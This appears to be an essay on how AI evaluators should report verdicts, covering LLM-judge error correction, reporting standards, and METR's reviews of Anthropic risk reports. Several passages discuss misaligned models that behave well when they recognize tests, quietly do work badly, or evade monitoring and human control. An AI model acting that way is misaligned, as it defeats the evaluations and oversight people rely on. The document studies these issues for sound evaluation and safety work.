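| Open-ended answers approved (judged, 40% of the total) | A 60%, B 70%, from 500 answers each |
| Total | A 66.0, B 67.6 |
| Judge | Model name and version; prompt and rubric attached |
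| Judge's measured error | Sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.80 on each system, from 100 good and 100 bad answers per system |
| Without the judge | A wins, 70 to 66 |
| Break-even point | B wins only if it leads by more than 6 points on open-ended answers |
| Corrected total | A 64.9, B 68.2 |
| B's corrected lead | 3.3 points, 95% interval from about −2 to 8 |
| Label | Undetermined |

The interval for B's lead combines the variances of the two corrected rates. It treats the test scores as exact and the errors on A and B as independent.

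The estimate still favors B, so a company that has to choose today could reasonably pick it. But a company that already uses A and would have to pay to switch has good reason to collect more labels first, and it couldn't learn that from the one-line version.

### What existing standards ask for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for how AI developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organizations while developing it. The standard covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests.

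In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed practitioners, and built a system that combines published results with information about each benchmark and model. The third source of advice is the July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

| Standard | The judge | The judge's accuracy | The conclusion |
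|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | The base model, any changes to it and the grading process | Whether anyone compared it with people or with other automated graders | How the evidence supports it and what would falsify it |
| The Network's guide | The same rubrics and graders for every system | Validation against human judgments, and a check for bias | Out of scope |
| Evaluation Cards | The metric behind each score | A group of items on scoring and validation | Groups of items on reporting, transparency and replication |

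None of the three has an item for reporting which component decided the verdict. STREAM comes closest, because it asks developers to connect their overall conclusion to the evaluation results. But a developer could do that by listing five evaluations that support the conclusion, without mentioning that it would change if one of them were wrong.

Evaluation Cards would help a reader work out whether proxy judgments decided a verdict. Reuel and colleagues trace every score through five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to the metric. For example, a reader who sees that a model scored 0.994 on MATH can find out that the number is its accuracy on one part of a particular version of that benchmark. A reader could trace a composite index down to its judged parts in the same way, but would still have to recalculate the index without them.

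STREAM is also weaker on model graders than on human ones. Its checklist requires the level of agreement among human graders, but for a model grader it requires only a statement of whether the model was compared with people or with another automated grader. A developer could meet that requirement by comparing two judges that make the same mistakes. A single agreement figure also wouldn't show whether the judge is more lenient with one system than with another.

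STREAM (McCaslin et al.) recommends that developers leave dangerous details out of the public report, show them to an independent third party, and include a statement from that party. The company could do the same if trade secrets keep it from publishing its rubric.

The Network also says that an evaluator who changes the grading rubric after seeing early outputs should record what changed, why, and how it affected the results. In the studies by Asgari and colleagues, rubric revisions changed pass rates by tens of points, so a report that gives only the final rubric can leave out the decision that most affected the results.

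The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a draft standard, NIST AI 800-2, that covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST released the initial public draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31. The Network's guide still linked to that initial draft in July. NIST asked commenters which important practices were missing, and a requirement to state what decided the verdict would fit in the part on reporting.

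Adding an item to a standard achieves little if evaluators don't fill it in. Reuel and colleagues applied their system to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually can't compare it with anyone else's.

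### Withhold the verdict when nobody has validated the scorer

An evaluator with an unvalidated judge can decline to give a verdict. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) includes this option in a method for auditing safety benchmarks. The method edits a question's wording or meaning and checks whether the score changes only when it should. Li and colleagues tried it on all ten combinations of five benchmarks and two small models.

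A combination counts as confirmed only if it passes six checks. If it passes the numerical checks but nobody has compared the scorer with a reference or with human labels, the audit marks it "scorer-unvalidated" and gives no verdict. Three of the ten combinations received this status. None of the ten could be confirmed, because Li and colleagues had not yet implemented two of the six checks.

The unvalidated scorers were simple programs, not language models. One detected refusals by searching for ten word patterns, and nobody had measured how many refusals it missed, so its results are proxy judgments too.

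Li and colleagues also found faults that a reader could not have detected from the scores. On one benchmark, an early version of their scorer could read only 44% of a model's answers and marked the rest wrong. Their fix for a different fault introduced a new one that made some measured changes exactly zero. They noticed only because they inspected the scorer's raw output.

Their labels give each combination only one status, and a failed numerical check takes precedence over an unvalidated scorer. As a result, only three of the four combinations that used an unvalidated scorer are labeled that way. The company's report should list every known problem, because someone who fixes the numerical fault may otherwise think the result is ready to use.

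### A safety verdict with little to verify

Some of the most important verdicts about AI concern harms that have not happened, so evaluators have few facts to check them against. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Anthropic supported this verdict with eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to cause harm covertly, that the expected harm from misalignment it already knew about was low, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. It also claimed that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general was "very unlikely".

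Four lines of evidence support that last claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of the models' behavior. Anthropic judged that each line makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the combined claim is stronger than any one line would support alone.

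Lines of evidence can add up in this way if they are independent. Suppose each of the four would miss a misaligned model 30% of the time. All four would miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴) if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time if they all miss the same models. Anthropic lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. This could cause shared errors, because a misaligned model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could pass several kinds of assessment.

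The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the risk assessment. That review is a proxy judgment from the model family that the assessment covers, so it adds little independent support.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could check whether the evidence in the report supported the conclusion, but not whether Anthropic had measured or described that evidence correctly.

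Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

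Jurkovic and colleagues therefore agree with Anthropic's verdict but disagree about what supports it. The disagreement matters for the next model because, if the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, that reason weakens with every gain in capability. Good alignment or strong safeguards might keep the risk low for longer. A reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this difference.

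By the test given earlier, the verdict is undetermined, because nobody has established how often Anthropic's methods would detect a dangerously misaligned model. This is like not knowing a judge's specificity. "Undetermined" means that the evidence would probably have looked much the same if the risk had been somewhat higher, not that the risk is high.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After receiving Anthropic's feedback, Jurkovic and colleagues clarified some wording and improved part of their method, but kept their conclusions. Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply. When Anthropic released a pilot version of such a report in 2025, it largely agreed with the reviewers but did not endorse every concern.

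### Rule out a capability when the tests are too easy

Developers also must decide whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to automate AI research. A test can rule out the capability only if the model fails tasks that a system with the capability would pass. Once a model passes nearly all the tasks, the test is *saturated*, and the evaluator has to rely on other evidence.

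In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

That judgment drew on the trend across earlier models, a small amount of information from Anthropic, and weaknesses METR had observed. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. METR's short summary is a good example for such reports because METR states there that the tests alone did not settle the question and lists the evidence that did.

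The uncertainty can be large even when a test produces a number. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports METR's estimate that an early version of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a company's threshold were 40 hours, the interval would include values on both sides of it, and the test result would be undetermined.

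#### Staff surveys

Some developers survey their own staff for evidence about a model's risk. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. Its evidence included a survey about how staff used the model. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

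METR criticized the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. It also cited its own earlier research showing that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative when summarizing the results. A single answer can matter in a small survey, so a report should say how many people were asked and how many answered, and should show the result both with missing answers counted as positive and with them counted as negative.

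A unanimous answer from a small group is also weak evidence. If 20 people answer and none thinks that the model could replace a researcher, up to about 14% of similar staff could still think so, at 95% confidence. Even a survey of the whole company would measure only what staff believe. Baig and colleagues found that experienced researchers' first scores for research proposals agreed about as often as they would by chance. An evaluator who relies on expert opinion should therefore report how far the experts agreed before they discussed the question.

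METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. In an earlier review of a report on possible sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) also gave weight to several weeks of use without major incidents.

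An absence of incidents is useful evidence only if someone would have noticed an incident. A model that openly takes over a company's research would be hard to miss, but one that quietly does its work badly might go unnoticed. The report should say who was looking for incidents and what they could have seen.

#### Evidence that readers can't see

In a news story carried by Webull, Anthropic said its models did not meet its threshold for additional safeguards against automated research. But it had become less confident in that conclusion because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate. It also thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

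In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A report needs to label these two verdicts separately, because combining them under the heading "low risk" would hide the disagreement about the threshold.

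METR had access to extensive non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But METR wrote that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In October, METR could publish its whole review but had seen only Anthropic's own report. In November, it had seen much more but couldn't show readers most of the evidence that had persuaded it. METR partly made up for this with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that the conclusion depends on redacted evidence they can't check.

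Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can "verify" safety claims yet. Companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model would undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks don't resolve this, because training may have taught the model only to do well on them.

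Developers can make such claims easier to check by committing in advance to how they will interpret the results. STREAM asks them to state which results would rule a capability in or out, what would falsify their conclusion, and whether they registered those conditions beforehand. It also asks them to report any notable disagreement about what the results mean. If a test is saturated, the developer would have to admit in advance that no result could rule the capability out. The developer would then have time to build harder tasks, or to prepare safeguards on the assumption that the model has the capability.

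### The shortest useful report

An evaluator might object that nobody will read a ten-row table or pay for hundreds of labels. The company can fit the most important facts into four sentences:

> B scores 67.6 overall and A scores 66.0, but on the tests alone, A wins 70 to 66. B is better overall only if it truly leads by more than 6 points on the open-ended answers. Nobody has measured the judge's error, so the result is undetermined.

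This version requires no labels. A program can fill in the first three sentences from the saved scores and the combination rule. This matters because evaluators have rarely adopted forms they have to fill in by hand, as Reuel and colleagues note.

To replace "undetermined" with a stronger label, the company needs people to label answers. The number depends on how far B's lead on the open-ended answers is from the break-even point. If people label a random sample from each system and nobody uses the judge's verdicts, the number needed is at most about

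labels per system = 1.92 / *d*²,

where *d* is that distance as a fraction. The formula comes from setting the 95% margin of error for the difference between two shares equal to *d*, and assuming that half of each system's answers are good, which is the worst case.

| Distance from break-even | Labels per system |
|---|---|
| 4 points | 1,200 |
| 8.3 points | 280 |
| 15 points | 85 |
| 20 points | 48 |

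B's corrected lead is 14.3 points, 8.3 more than the break-even gap of 6. At the corrected shares of good answers, the company would need about 250 labels per system, or about 170 if it combined them with the judge's verdicts on all 500 answers using the tuned form of prediction-powered inference. Labeling 170 answers per system would take about 57 hours, with two people labeling each answer and five minutes per label. The labels would also provide rough estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each system.

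These samples are the smallest that could work. If B's true lead is exactly 14.3 points, the estimate will fall below that about half the time, and the interval will then include a win for A. For an 80% chance of a clear result, the company would need slightly more than its 500 questions, even if people labeled every answer. If the judge graded many more questions, about 260 human labels per system would be enough.

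When the result is close to break-even, a live test with customers might cost less than labeling. If B were only 4 points past break-even, the company would need up to 1,200 labels per system to learn whether B's answers earn the higher total.
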